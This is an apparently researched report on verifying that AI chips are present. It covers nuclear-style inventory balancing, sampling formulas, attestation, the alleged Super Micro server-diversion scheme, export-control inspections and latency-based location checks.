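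Nuclear plants have long used the same balance. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted for* defines it as opening inventory plus increases, minus decreases and closing inventory. Plants that process uranium powder or plutonium solution seldom get exactly zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays in the equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (1987), the US rule for plants handling weapons-usable material, therefore allows for measurement error. For uranium, it requires an investigation when the difference exceeds both 300 grams and three times the standard error.

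Chips are easier to account for because staff can count them as whole items. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, covers the equivalent case in its 2015 guide, *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*. Under the guide, the difference between the records and the count should be zero at a site that holds only whole items, such as fuel assemblies. Any other result means that an item is lost, stolen or misplaced, or that the record-keeping is inadequate. Chip owners can use the same standard.

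The difference can be zero even when a chip is missing, if staff also find one that nobody recorded. Similarly, Northfield's difference of 16 could consist of 19 missing chips and three unrecorded ones. Staff therefore need to compare the two lists by serial number.

### Explaining the sixteen

Northfield should first ask Harbour to preserve its camera footage and door logs, which may expire before anyone finds the answer. It can then test the innocent explanations, starting with the quickest:

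1. **The counters missed them.** Two different people rescan the places where the inventory lists the chips.
2. **They have the wrong serials in the records.** Somebody may have mistyped a number or replaced a label. The count should then also have turned up unlisted serials.
3. **They moved during the count.** A server that went from an uncounted room to a counted one would escape both teams.
4. **They never arrived.** The 512 new chips came in 64 servers. If staff loaded the supplier's list without scanning the delivery, two of those servers may never have reached the dock.
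5. **They left lawfully, but nobody recorded it.** The repair firm and the recycler can send their own lists of serials. Northfield recorded eight retired servers, but the recycler may have collected ten.
6. **They are elsewhere on the property.** Staff search staging rooms, test benches and other buildings.

The pattern of missing units also helps explain the discrepancy. Two complete missing servers suggest a delivery or disposal error, or a theft through the loading dock. Sixteen single modules missing from different servers suggest poor repair records or somebody stealing modules one at a time.

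An explanation has to match the sixteen serial numbers, so a recycler's receipt for sixteen other chips does not explain the difference. The US nuclear rule lets a plant close an alarm if a clerical or computational error clearly caused it. Otherwise, the plant must identify another cause or show that it has lost no material.

Northfield should not reduce its ledger to 10,427 until it has finished this work. The reduction removes the missing chips from the next opening figure, so the next count can balance without them.

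### What a random sample can find

A full count takes time, so auditors often check a random sample. Suppose the inventory lists N chips, d of them are missing, and staff look for n chips chosen at random. The probability that they find no gap is

P(no gap) = [(N − d)! × (N − n)!] ÷ [N! × (N − d − n)!]

where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies when nobody checks the same chip twice. It follows from multiplying the chances at each step. The first chip is present with probability (N − d)/N, the next with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Los Alamos National Laboratory uses the formula to decide how many nuclear items to measure, according to Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (2015).

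For an inventory of 10,000 chips, it gives these sample sizes:

| Chips missing | Value at $31,000 each | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3.1 million | About 294 |
| 10 | $310,000 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | $31,000 | 9,500 |

If ten chips were missing, a sample of 294 would detect the loss only about 26 percent of the time. Sampling can detect large losses with little effort, but detecting small thefts reliably requires a full or continuous count.

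Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA uses an approximation. It can be written as n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d)), where β is the acceptable chance of missing the loss. The formula is easy to put in a spreadsheet and gives sample sizes of 296 and 2,589 for the first two rows of the table.

Auditors often describe the loss they are looking for as a percentage, which can make a small sample sound more reassuring than it is. For 95 percent confidence that less than 3 percent of items are defective, Wendelberger's tables give a sample of 98 for 10,000 items and 99 for ten million. But 3 percent of 10,000 chips is 300, worth more than $9 million. Anyone who receives a clean sampling report should ask how large a loss the sample was designed to find.

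Checking all eight chips in each of a random set of servers saves walking, but the number of servers to check then depends on how the missing chips were spread among them. Suppose 16 chips are missing from a site with 1,300 servers. If each came from a different server, checking about 220 servers gives a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. If they were the contents of two complete servers, staff would have to look for about 1,010 servers to have the same chance. In that case, it would be simpler to walk past every rack and scan every chassis.

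### Why a label scan is not enough

The formula assumes that staff will recognise a missing chip when they check its place. If a thief has left a non-working replica with a copied label, the replica will pass every label scan, so increasing the sample from 294 to 10,000 would not reveal the swap.

Nuclear inspectors plan for this problem. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos training guide, treats replacing items with dummies as the only way to divert material from a site that holds whole items. Inspectors therefore count every item and measure a random few. In the guide's example, a power station has 100 fuel assemblies, and a diverter would need 15 of them to get enough uranium for one weapon. Measuring five gives inspectors at least a 50 percent chance of finding a dummy, and one failed item is enough to fail the inspection.

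Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar two-stage check for chips. Staff screen the chips by scanning serial numbers, then confirm the results with attestation, the signed proof of identity. Chips that are running can go through both stages remotely, so the random sample is most useful for spares and other boxed stock.

Suppose Northfield has 160 spares. Two counters scan every label, then test 49 randomly chosen modules in a test machine. If eight of the 160 are replicas, the counters have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At 15 minutes per module, the tests take about 12 hours. The counters should watch each module go into the machine and compare its signed identity with the certificate stored for that label. Otherwise, a genuine chip in another room could supply the signed identity. If any module fails, they should test all the others.

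Seals can reduce this work. Los Alamos checks that sealed items are present and their seals intact, and measures a sample of the unsealed ones. Northfield could likewise seal each spare after a successful test and sample a smaller share of the sealed cartons.

### Continuous counting

Management software can check running chips every few minutes. Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service generally available in May 2026, free for data-centre GPU customers, according to Converge Digest (2026). A program on each server sends regular signals, called heartbeats, and the service shows when each machine last sent one. The service also runs integrity checks daily or on demand. It supports attestation only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It also monitors the older Hopper chips, but their owners need to arrange attestation separately.

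A heartbeat shows that a server is running, but not that all its GPUs are there, so the owner's system has to compare each server's list of GPUs with the eight serials it expects. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe an early version in which a single undetected GPU could stop the program from sending a server's initial inventory. The program now lists the GPUs it detects, so a server with a missing module may appear with seven. Another fault, also since corrected, produced duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which would have made a count of distinct serials too low.

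When a chip stops replying, it may have failed, lost power or lost its network connection. The monitoring program may also have crashed, or somebody may have removed the chip.

| Evidence | Suggests a fault | Suggests a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby servers | Several on the same switch or power supply went silent together | Only this server is affected |
| Error log | Similar errors in the days before | No earlier trouble |
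| Door and lid sensors | No opening | An opening without a repair ticket |
| Restart | The chip replies again | The chip is still absent |
| Visual check | The right module is in its slot | The slot is empty or holds another module |

When a chip doesn't respond, only the visual check can settle whether it is still in the server. Nvidia's driver logs numbered errors called Xids, and Xid 79 means that a GPU has "fallen off the bus", so the server has lost contact with it. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes this happening to GPUs in one of its eight-GPU servers, often because of a problem with the parts that carry signals to them. The GPUs may reappear after a power cycle, and different slots may fail the next time. Removing a module could plausibly produce the same message, and Nvidia's *Xid Errors* notes that the code alone does not always identify the cause.

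Staff should save the complete message and related log entries, including times and GPU identifiers, as Nvidia's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* recommends. If a lid or rack opened near the time of the failure, someone should inspect the slot immediately. Otherwise, inspecting it by the next working day is reasonable.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software cannot detect spares and other stock without power, and it shows a running server only after someone enrols it. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the program on the server supplies the name of the server's location group, so the location shown is what the operator entered. Nvidia describes the service as optional and says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology.

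Fleet Intelligence can automatically remove machines from its active list after they have been offline for a chosen period. This setting is off by default and leaves an audit trail, but an owner worried about theft should keep it off, or at least report every removal to the asset manager. Otherwise the removal of a stolen server could look like routine cleanup. The service can also produce inventory reports with a digital signature that guards against later changes, but these reports omit any server that nobody enrolled.

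Electricity use provides a rough second check on the chip count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing a data centre's actual power use with what its declared chips should need, mainly to detect undeclared chips. This is too coarse to detect small thefts. At about one kilowatt each, Northfield's sixteen missing chips would reduce power use by about 16 kilowatts in a building that uses more than 10 megawatts, and ordinary changes in workload would hide that difference.

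### Who should count, and how often

The people who look after the chips should not be the only ones who count them. The IAEA recommends that the people counting be independent of those responsible for the material, and that nobody count alone. At Northfield, an employee from another department could scan the spares, watched by a Harbour employee who has no access to the cage on other days. The scanner should send its results directly to the asset manager, and nobody with permission to edit the inventory should take part in the count.

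Los Alamos gives its counters a list of items and their locations. This makes items easier to find, but a careless or dishonest counter could tick off an item without looking. With bar codes, chip counters can work without a list, and software can compare their scans with the inventory records.

Two employees can also work together to falsify records. The US nuclear rule requires safeguards against any single employee falsifying records, and against collusion between someone in accounting and someone with control over both accounting and physical security. A data centre should consider what its storekeeper and a guard could hide together. Records that neither controls, such as the repair firm's receipts, make it harder for them to hide missing chips.

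Nothing should enter or leave an area during its count. The IAEA recommends stopping movements and suggests marking counted items with coloured stickers. Los Alamos also locks the affected areas in its accounting software so that nobody can enter a transaction. A data centre cannot stop repairs for several days, but it can freeze one room at a time for a few hours.

A reasonable schedule for a site of Northfield's size would be:

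| Stock | Check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Running GPUs | Software list against expected serials | Continuously, with a daily review of gaps |
| Spares and failed modules | Label and seal check by two people | Weekly |
| 20 to 30 random serials | Find each chip and check its neighbours | Weekly |
| Random sample of spares | Attestation in a test machine | Quarterly |
| Whole site | Every chassis and loose module | Quarterly |

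For a full count, two people can scan 1,300 servers in about 22 hours at one minute per chassis. They can check the lid seals, match each chassis to the software's list of GPUs, and open only a few servers at random.

US nuclear plants under the rule must take a physical inventory at least every six months. New plants start with one every two months until the regulator approves the longer interval. A new data centre could do the same, since its staff and records are untested. The rule also requires more frequent checks where storage is less secure. For the most sensitive items, sampling must be able to detect a loss of a specified size within 30 days if they are in a vault, and within three working days for most of those kept elsewhere in the protected area. Chips in a staging room similarly need more frequent checks than chips in a locked cage.

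### What difference should trigger an investigation

Every missing serial needs an explanation, but one missing module does not justify closing the loading dock. Northfield might use these thresholds:

| Finding after a rescan | Response |
|---|---|
| One missing or unlisted chip | Open a case that day and resolve it within three working days |
| Two or more missing from one room, or one missing with a broken seal or unexplained door opening | Call the security manager and stop goods leaving that area |
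| A complete server or at least eight chips missing | Stop all removals from the site and recount the affected area immediately |

Without the rescan, ordinary scanning errors would cause constant alarms. If counters miss one label in a thousand, a count of 10,443 chips will wrongly show about ten as missing.

The deadline for explaining a difference should be fixed in advance. US nuclear plants set a time limit for resolving each type of alarm and normally have to notify the regulator within 24 hours if they exceed it. Without a limit, a storekeeper can keep a case open for months by promising to look again.

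Someone should also add up small losses over time and across sites. If a company writes off three chips per quarter at each of its ten sites, it loses 120 chips a year, worth about $3.7 million, even though each site manager might regard three as normal. The IAEA advises reviewing past irregularities together to see whether they are related.

### Signs of a manipulated count

The IAEA warns that a dishonest insider may change bar codes or seals before a count, or deliberately create an irregularity to disguise a removal. In a chip count, the warning signs include:

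- Scan times that are too close together. Forty labels in 20 seconds may mean someone scanned a printed sheet.
- Inventory edits just before or after the count, especially backdated repairs and disposals.
- The same serial in two rooms, or stock that arrives in a room shortly before the counters do.
- New labels on old modules, or seal numbers that don't match the log.
- A locked room whose key is unavailable on the day, or a storekeeper who insists on counting it alone.
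- Sealed cartons that weigh less than others of the same model.

None of these proves theft. Technicians replace damaged labels, and people lose keys. A count with no errors can also be suspicious if earlier counts of the same room always had a few misreads. The best response is an unannounced recount of that room by people from another site, who choose which cartons to open only when they arrive.

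## Proving to an outside inspector that the chips are there

An honest owner can check whether its chips are present by counting them. An outside inspector has a harder job because the people who provide the records and let the inspector in may be the ones who moved the chips.

### Why sellers and governments check after a sale

Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US export rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells their chips, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. But a seller that notices a warning sign, such as an order far too large for the buyer's business, must ask questions. It cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to discuss the end use. Visiting the buyer after delivery is one way to check, and the seller can still refuse the next order.

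The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to BIS's enforcement chief (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but the Justice Department has to indict people and seek their extradition before a US court can imprison them.

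BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. It makes a few before shipment, to see whether a buyer is reliable, and the rest afterwards, to see whether the goods arrived and stayed. BIS regulations let it examine an exporter's documents, but to inspect a foreign warehouse, its officers need the company's consent and usually the host government's cooperation. Their main leverage is that BIS can place a company it cannot verify on its Unverified List, which makes further US exports to that company harder.

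### How few inspectors there are

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These checks covered every kind of controlled product, not only chips. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, and many exports need no licence. Even if each check had concerned a different application, the checks would have covered only about 6 percent of the applications.

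Export control officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the checks. Congresswoman Kamlager-Dove said in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks* that there were only 11 such officers in recent years. Each officer therefore made nearly 150 checks a year, which left less than two working days for each check, including travel and the written report. Investigators at home are stretched too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average enforcement agent's load at 26 cases and 19 leads.

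Staffing abroad has since grown. The figures below come from July 2026 testimony by the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The increase is part of a $450 million request for the whole bureau. Congress had not decided on the request by 8 December 2026. The House bill would grant the full amount, $215 million more than in 2026 (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*). The House Appropriations Committee approved that bill 32 to 28 in May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate version would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice,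 Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. Stopgaps usually hold agencies near the previous year's spending, which for BIS was about $235 million. Both bills would give BIS far more than that, so it will probably get many of its new inspectors, but most are unlikely to start visiting data centres before late 2027.

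### The Super Micro case

The best-documented attempt to deceive chip inspectors is the alleged $2.5 billion diversion of servers made by Super Micro. The account below comes mainly from prosecutors, in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and one of the three men charged in March 2026 denies it.

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of Super Micro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales from its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. Super Micro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them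 to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Because of false documents, Super Micro's staff believed Company-1 was the end user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $250,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 2,000 servers.

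In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team audited the servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing. The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers (non-working replicas) and staged thousands of them during the scheme. When the Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection, the defendants reused some of the dummies. Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

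Prosecutors say this second staging took place in December 2025 and that Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Gerut reports in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest* (2026) that the group also arranged meals and vans for the team that set up the replicas. The Justice Department's account doesn't give the result of either visit, but the alleged reuse of the August replicas suggests that the company's audit had not exposed them.

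Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

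On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 chips outside Nvidia's catalogue (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)). These charges too are unproven. The executive joins two former Super Micro employees as a defendant in the $2.5 billion case, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*.

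### What would have exposed the replicas

The labels were probably genuine, so the decisive check would have been to run attestation on a few randomly chosen servers. Even a real server borrowed for the day would have failed, because its chips would have had the wrong identities. If nine out of ten servers in the warehouse were dummies, testing two would have given a 99 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

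Testing a boxed server requires a suitable power supply, a technician and perhaps an hour, and a warehouse may have neither the power nor the technician. In that case, an inspector can open a few servers and look for the GPU modules, or send the chosen servers under seal to a data centre for testing. Weighing the boxes is quicker, but someone who builds thousands of replicas could add ballast to match the real weight.

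The warehouse itself was a warning sign, because chips lose value as newer ones appear and a company that has spent billions on them has little reason to leave them in boxes for months. An inspector could have asked which data centre would house the servers and when its power connection would be ready.

The surveillance footage would have been even better evidence. If the purchase contract had entitled the inspector to a week of recordings from any storage site, the recordings might have shown people relabelling and repacking the dummies. An unannounced inspection would also have helped, because preparing so many dummies takes time.

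To stop impostors, Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing visitors' credentials with a list that the company submits in advance. But a dishonest company can put an impostor on its own list. The inspector should call the law firm on a number from an independent source, just as a shipper should call back a carrier.

### What the ratings mean

Avellar and Grunewald describe five ways to check on chips that do not depend on timing signals over a network. They rate how well each works against state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind shell firms, and brokers who exist only to divert chips. "High" means a method is hard for any of these to evade, "medium" means a sophisticated opponent can get around it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one can defeat it alone. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested the methods against a team trying to cheat.

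The costs in the table are rough estimates for a site with a few thousand chips.

| Method | Effectiveness rating | In use already? | Cost to the owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Something similar is | A few days of staff time | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes | One to three days of escorted access, brief interruptions | Staged equipment |
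| Fixed cameras | Medium | Something similar is | Tens of thousands of dollars to install, then little | Faked video |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Something similar is | Half a day for two or three staff | The site's staff hold the camera |
| Random return request | High | No | Downtime, courier and insurance for each chip | Covers only the chips requested |

### Tracing the documents

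The checker picks a random sample of exported chips and collects the licence or exemption, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement for each. The names, quantities and destinations should match across these documents. The checker then compares the documents with evidence that the chips moved, such as the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse's log.

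Avellar and Grunewald would limit this to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because following every resale through small firms in several countries is impractical. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, is more enthusiastic about paperwork. He said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that tracing and end-use checks were more realistic than new chip security features, which he expected to produce many false alarms.

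Companies could start tracing documents immediately, as Dunlap rightly says. But in the Super Micro case, the allegedly false papers were consistent with one another up to the delivery to Company-1. Only the logistics firm's records of the onward shipment could have contradicted them, and a checker in the United States could not easily have obtained those records. Document tracing is therefore best for catching careless sellers and for compiling the list of serial numbers that an inspector takes to the site.

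### Visiting in person

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its licence, end-use statement, rack map, shipping and receiving logs, and list of serial numbers. The inspectors check a random sample of chips against that list, test whether the equipment works, and look for signs that somebody has moved the stickers. They photograph what they find, attach the time and location to each image, and write a report listing every discrepancy.

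The "high" rating applies only if the inspection includes probing. If inspectors only read labels, the rating should be "low", because the alleged Super Micro scheme was designed to defeat label checks.

An inspector who knows only roughly how many chips to expect can still spot a large discrepancy. If a company has imported 20,000 chips and its only known building has power for 3,000, most of the chips must be somewhere else.

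### Watching by video

Fixed cameras let an inspector look at server rooms without travelling. Each camera should have its own identity certificate, so that the inspector can tell which camera sent the video, and should add the time and location to the video. Each should also be in view of another camera, which would record anyone who covers or moves it. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands.

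Avellar and Grunewald consider AI-generated video a significant threat. They suggest an encrypted stream that the inspector controls, unscripted requests to staff, and perhaps laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, so that anyone cheating would have to fool several systems at once. Data centres cannot buy the IAEA's purpose-built cameras. Some commercial cameras have built-in certificates, but a buyer should check whether they also record trustworthy times and locations.

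In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor tells them to, for example, turn left at the next aisle, open the third rack, or hold up a piece of paper with a code the auditor has just read out. The auditor then compares the layout and serial numbers with the documents. This method suits rented space, where a tenant may not be allowed to install permanent cameras, because it doesn't need them.

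Even with genuine live video, an auditor cannot tell a working server from a good replica. The auditor should choose a server on screen, send it a challenge and have the employee unplug it from the network partway through. If replies keep arriving after that, the chips sending them are somewhere else.

All these visits, in person or virtual, are to sites the owner has declared. The IAEA's early inspections also concentrated on declared sites, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors should therefore compare what they find with customs data, power contracts and purchases from other suppliers.

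### Asking for a chip back

With a random return request, the chip travels instead of the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald set out how it would work:

1. BIS builds a registry of controlled chips by serial number and owner.
2. BIS or an accredited auditor draws serial numbers at random.
3. The owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office nearby, through an established courier such as DHL or FedEx.
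4. Staff there check each chip's identity and return it. A late, missing or altered chip leads to an investigation or a site visit.

Data centres already replace broken chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or nine for every 2,000. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that return requests would add only a small fraction to this work. That holds for one or two requests a year at a site with 2,000 chips, but two per quarter would nearly double the number of replacements. Returns are even harder with newer 72-chip racks, where several GPUs share a tray with other processors, so returning one chip can mean shipping a tray worth more than $100,000.

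The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Meeting it is good evidence but not proof, since a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours and a smuggler could perhaps retrieve a single chip from a cooperative customer in time. Retrieving 20 at once from several customers would be much harder. Occasional requests for many chips at once are therefore more informative than frequent requests for single chips, although they interrupt more work.

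Embassy staff would need secure storage and training. They would also need a machine that can run the chips, because if they only read labels, an owner could put the requested serial number on a different chip or a replica. A valuable chip collected at short notice also tempts thieves, so the owner should know who pays if the courier loses it. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

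A seller could include the same right in its sales contracts without waiting for BIS, naming its own regional repair depot as the destination.

### Data centres that must report

BIS's validated end-user programme lets approved companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Data Center Validated End Users can receive AI chips this way, but they must keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months.

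Ordinary buyers have no such duty. Suppose an overseas company imports 5,000 chips over three years, lawfully sells 1,000, scraps 300 and moves 700 to a second building. US export filings still show 5,000 chips delivered. An inspector who finds 3,000 in the first building has no official record of what happened to the other 2,000. With a log of each chip's arrival, movement and departure, the inspector could trace every one.

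The data centre writes the six-month report itself, so a dishonest operator can copy last period's list. The reports are also too infrequent to reveal missing chips quickly. In the Super Micro case, servers worth $510 million allegedly left for China in about three weeks. If a chip disappears the day after a report, BIS could still list it as present for half a year. A buyer who wants to be trusted could send a monthly list with signed evidence from the running chips.

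It is unclear how much the data-centre programme is used. Avellar and Grunewald describe its duties as current in September 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists no data-centre approval among its regulatory actions for fiscal 2025. The older, general programme shrank at the end of 2025, when BIS removed three Chinese facilities from it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. Anyone planning to buy chips under the data-centre programme should get BIS to confirm in writing that it is accepting applications and which conditions apply.

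### The case for private auditors

Since BIS has so few inspectors, Avellar and Grunewald propose that it accredit private auditors to do much of the inspection work. No such scheme exists yet. Auditors could specialise in data centres, whereas a BIS officer may inspect machine tools one day and chips the next. The number of auditors could also grow with exports, because companies that trade in chips would pay for them.

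BIS already orders audits as part of some penalties, which sets a precedent for compulsory audits, but only after a violation. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to two annual audits in a settlement over illegal exports, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*.

An auditor who depends on the exporter for future business has a reason not to look too hard. At Super Micro, for example, a board committee advised by a law firm and forensic accountants reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls, as Gerut reports. Prosecutors say the diversion scheme had already begun by then, around October 2023. The reviewers may have been honest, since the 11 transactions may not have included any sales to Company-1, but whoever commissions a review can influence what it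 covers.

One solution is for exporters to pay into a common fund and for BIS to assign the auditors and choose the sites. BIS could also reinspect a random 5 percent of audited sites and withdraw accreditation from firms that missed obvious problems. This would take some of BIS's scarce staff, but far fewer than if BIS inspected every site itself.

Getting access abroad is harder. A private auditor has no legal power to enter a warehouse in Malaysia, so the sales contract has to grant the right of access, and each reseller has to include it in the contract with the next buyer. The host government may object to foreign auditors who report to Washington. A local firm would probably be more welcome, but also more exposed to pressure from local officials or a powerful client.

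Data-centre owners also have secrets to protect. A rack map shows how much computing power a company has and how it connects its machines, and photographs may reveal customers' names. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, inspectors would upload their photographs and inventory screenshots to a BIS database, and many foreign companies would resist this. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to study the map on site and take away only the serial numbers, the test results and a list of discrepancies, plus photographs if something is wrong.

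### A plan for a 2,000-chip site

Suppose a site has 245 eight-chip servers and 40 spare modules, for a total of 2,000 chips worth about $62 million. Two inspectors can check it in two long days. They may work for the seller, an audit firm or a government. The purchase contract must already give them the right to enter at 24 hours' notice, test the equipment and see recent camera footage.

1. **Before giving notice**, get the list of delivered serial numbers from the server builder, along with the chip identities it recorded before shipping. Do not rely on the site's own list. Choose 27 servers and 12 spares at random and tell nobody which ones.
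2. **The day before**, ask for the rack map, all records of repairs, sales and removals, and the names of everyone who will attend. Call their employers on independently found numbers.
3. **On arrival**, stop all hardware from leaving. Ask for the past week's footage from the dock and storerooms, and look for unexplained deliveries or people handling labels.
4. **Walk past every rack** and scan all 245 chassis, which takes about four hours. Meanwhile, have the inspectors' own software challenge every running chip. It should receive 1,960 valid replies from the expected identities.
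5. **Test the 27 chosen servers**, naming each one only when its turn comes. Let staff move its work elsewhere, then unplug its network cables so that no chip elsewhere can answer for it, connect a laptop directly and challenge its eight chips again. At 20 minutes each, this takes nine hours.
6. **Open three of the 27** and compare the printed serial numbers inside with the ones the software reads.
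7. **Weigh all 40 spares** and run the 12 chosen ones in a test machine, which takes about three hours.
8. **Before leaving**, give the site a list of every missing, extra or silent chip and three working days to explain each one by serial number. If any item proves to be a replica, treat all untested stock as unverified and keep the exit ban in place.
9. **Between visits**, challenge all running chips every month and ask for one named module back each quarter.

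If a tenth of the servers were replicas, the sample of 27 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If a fifth of the spares were fake, the sample of 12 would have about the same chance of including one. An inspector with only one day should keep the full chassis walk and the network challenge, cut the server sample to nine, and tell the client that the result is weaker.

The direct tests take the 27 servers out of use for a total of 72 chip-hours, worth a few hundred dollars at ordinary rental prices. Stopping a large training job unexpectedly could cost much more, so the owner should save the job's progress before the tests begin. Including travel, the visit might cost $15,000, about 0.02 percent of the chips' value.

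## Locating chips remotely and disabling stolen ones

Between inspections, a computer at a known place can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message. Nobody has to travel, but the chip must be switched on and connected to a network. Some engineers would also build chips that stop working after they are stolen, an idea Nvidia opposes.

### How a reply time limits the distance

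GPS is a poor fit for this job, because its signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. The alternative relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, uses that limit as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts its own clock.
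2. The chip signs the number with its private key, as in the identity check used for inventories, and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. It repeats the exchange, perhaps 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because network traffic can only add delay.
5. It converts that time into a maximum distance.

If the chip is d kilometres from the landmark and the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered at least 2d kilometres. The signal travels at most 200 km per millisecond, so 2d ≤ 200t and d ≤ 100t. The chip is therefore at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round trip, even if the outward and return routes differ. Only the landmark's clock times the trip, so changing the clock on the chip's server doesn't affect this limit.

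Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, receives a valid reply from the chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip is therefore within 500 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply through fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. It could still be in Singapore itself or on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur could rule out both, since a 1-millisecond reply would place the chip within 100 km of the city.

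Ruling out all of China requires a stricter limit than ruling out Shenzhen, because the island of Hainan, in the far south, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Round trip from Singapore | Maximum distance through fibre | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | Consistent with Kuala Lumpur; not in China |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | Not in China, unless the signal took a route faster than fibre |
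| 25 ms | 2,500 km | Not in Shenzhen, but possibly in Hainan |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | Could be almost anywhere in China, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection |

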